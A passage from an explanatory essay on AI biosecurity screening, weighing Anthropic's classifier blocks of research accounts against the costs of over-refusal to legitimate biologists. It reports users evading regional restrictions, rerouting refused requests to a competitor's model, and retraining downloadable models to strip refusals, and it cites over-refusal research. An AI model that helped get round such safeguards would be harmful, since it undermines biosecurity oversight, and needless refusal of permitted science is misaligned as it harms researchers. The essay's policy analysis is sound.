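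The first grant application weakens the argument that every flag reveals a hazard. The classifier followed its rule correctly in blocking the application, but Anthropic still could not establish what the scientists wanted. A correct flag means only that a text falls in a restricted category. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a block does not by itself indicate that the user broke the rules.

Some press coverage lost this distinction. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* says the scientists used the models to create potential biological weapons. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* is more careful and reports that Anthropic withheld details partly because it was uncertain of the scientists' aims. But "blocked" in the headline fits only some of the cases, since the classifiers let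 three of the five projects largely through and Anthropic banned the accounts afterwards.

Anthropic treats the users' efforts to hide their location and identity as a warning sign. That evidence is ambiguous, because anyone in an unsupported country has to get around the restriction to use Claude, whether they study soil bacteria or something dangerous. The toxin researchers' accounts were banned for breaking the regional rules.

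The company concludes that a classifier cannot allow the benefits of such ambiguous work while preventing the harm, and that trusted access is the only safe way to offer its strongest biological capabilities. The cases support the first conclusion well but give less support to the second, because some of these researchers worked in credible institutions or on state-supported programmes. A company that checked their credentials would still have had to decide which governments and institutes to trust.

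### What broad blocks cost

Critics of strict screening argue that it slows medicine, and Anthropic conceded in August that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers when the model launched. Strict screening also harms teaching, because a student whose coursework question is blocked is unlikely to qualify for a professional access programme.

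The loss to patients is harder to estimate. In April 2026, Axios reported that only a few AI-discovered or AI-designed drugs had reached clinical trials, and that no fully AI-discovered drug had passed phase 3, the large trials that usually precede approval. A defender of strict filters could argue from this that a few months of blocks have delayed few treatments. But drugs take years to test, so the newest models contributed little to those now in trials. AI may also speed up data analysis or experiment planning without anyone calling the result an AI-discovered drug.

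Critics also argue that strict filters push people towards less guarded models. One such model, DeepSeek-V3.1, answered most of BioTIER's restricted prompts. The threat report describes one case that supports this argument and one that supports the developers. The research platform behind the first grant application used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, so the filter may have changed only which model supplied the help. The other virus researcher stopped by the filters switched to weaker Claude models and got less help. A filter fails in this way only if the user has access to another model that is about as capable.

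Marshall and colleagues propose that developers adopt a common minimum standard, so that people can't get from one company what another refuses to provide. This would answer the critics' point without loosening any restrictions. The standard could cover only the most dangerous topics and leave the rest of biology open. But it would have to include downloadable models, which users can retrain to remove refusals.

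### What a miss could cost

Developers who favour strictness reply that wrongly blocking a researcher and wrongly helping an attacker should not be treated alike, because the first wastes time while the second could lead to an irreversible pandemic that kills millions. Anthropic cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which judges that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes. It fears that access to the full capabilities of frontier models could speed up these programmes.

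Critics can answer that there is little direct evidence that AI helps people at the laboratory bench. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which novices attempted virology-related laboratory protocols, some with help from language models. The trial found no statistically significant overall benefit. However, many participants in both groups failed to complete the whole workflow, which made a benefit hard to detect, and there were signs that the models helped with individual steps. The trial also used models from mid-2025.

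The trial involved novices, but developers now worry about experts too. A narrow filter can hinder novices, but hindering experts means restricting dual-use research that many legitimate scientists also do. Verified access loosens the filter for people with credentials and institutional affiliations, but a state weapons programme could also provide these.

Critics can fairly point out that none of this justifies blocking beginners. All five of Anthropic's cases concern advanced research, and a filter could have treated them the same way while still answering every question about growing harmless bacteria. Anthropic's August revision addressed this complaint, but it took weeks of work, which supports the company's claim that it had no precise filter ready at launch.

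### Refusal as one layer of several

Some people reject the choice between strict and permissive filters because text alone isn't enough to build a biological weapon. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and a place to work, and other safeguards apply to each of these. Companies that make DNA to order can compare the sequences with those of dangerous organisms and check the customer. Universities and institutes can review risky experiments before they begin. An order for a dangerous gene is easier to interpret than a question about one, so screening orders should cause fewer false alarms among students and others who never order one.

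Advocates of strict filters can reply that DNA screening and institutional review are incomplete safeguards and that a language model could weaken them. DNA screening covers only orders placed with companies that do it. BioTIER's highest-risk set includes detailed guidance on bypassing this screening, because a model that gave such guidance would undermine the safeguard. Institutional review can restrain a reckless scientist but does little when the institution itself supports the dangerous work, as in the Soviet bioweapons programme.

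Another safeguard is to restrict the data used to train AI systems. Axios reports that more than 100 scientists called for tighter controls on sensitive biological data used for this purpose. A model trained without the most dangerous material would need less filtering afterwards, but it might also be worse at related medical research. The filters used to remove that material from training data also produce false positives.

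Other safeguards are therefore a reason to loosen a filter only where they work. This hardly matters for a protocol that uses K-12 *E. coli*, because a correct answer gives those safeguards nothing extra to catch. It matters much more for dual-use virology, where a developer has to judge whether a DNA company or a biosafety committee would notice what the filter had let through.

### Facts and values in dispute

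Better evidence could settle several of these disagreements. Trials with current models and experienced scientists would show how much the models help experts, although Marshall and colleagues note that such studies are slow, expensive and ethically constrained. Companies could better estimate the lost research by tracking what verified and unverified biologists complete. They could also study whether people give up, use the fallback or go to another company after a block.

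Whether fewer missed hazards must mean more false alarms is also a factual question. Marshall and colleagues cite OR-Bench's finding that, across 32 models, those that blocked more toxic prompts also tended to reject more benign ones. They also cite *FalseReject*, which found that training on structured reasoning can reduce over-refusal without making a model less safe. These results are compatible, because OR-Bench describes existing models and *FalseReject* suggests that developers can build better ones.

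Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same numbers. Suppose that a strict filter makes 1,000 biologists each lose a week of work a year, and halves the annual chance of an attack that kills a million people from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. On average, it saves 50 lives a year. Some people would weigh those 50 lives directly against the medical value of the lost work. Others would accept much more lost work to avoid a catastrophe, because a pandemic can damage whole societies in ways that a death toll doesn't measure. Still others would give more weight to patients who are already ill than to a disaster that will probably never happen.

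People also disagree about who should lose access. A rule that excludes a whole country may stop a weapons programme from using the best models, but it also excludes a hospital scientist there who has done nothing wrong. Better classifiers would not settle whether that is fair, or whether a private company should decide.
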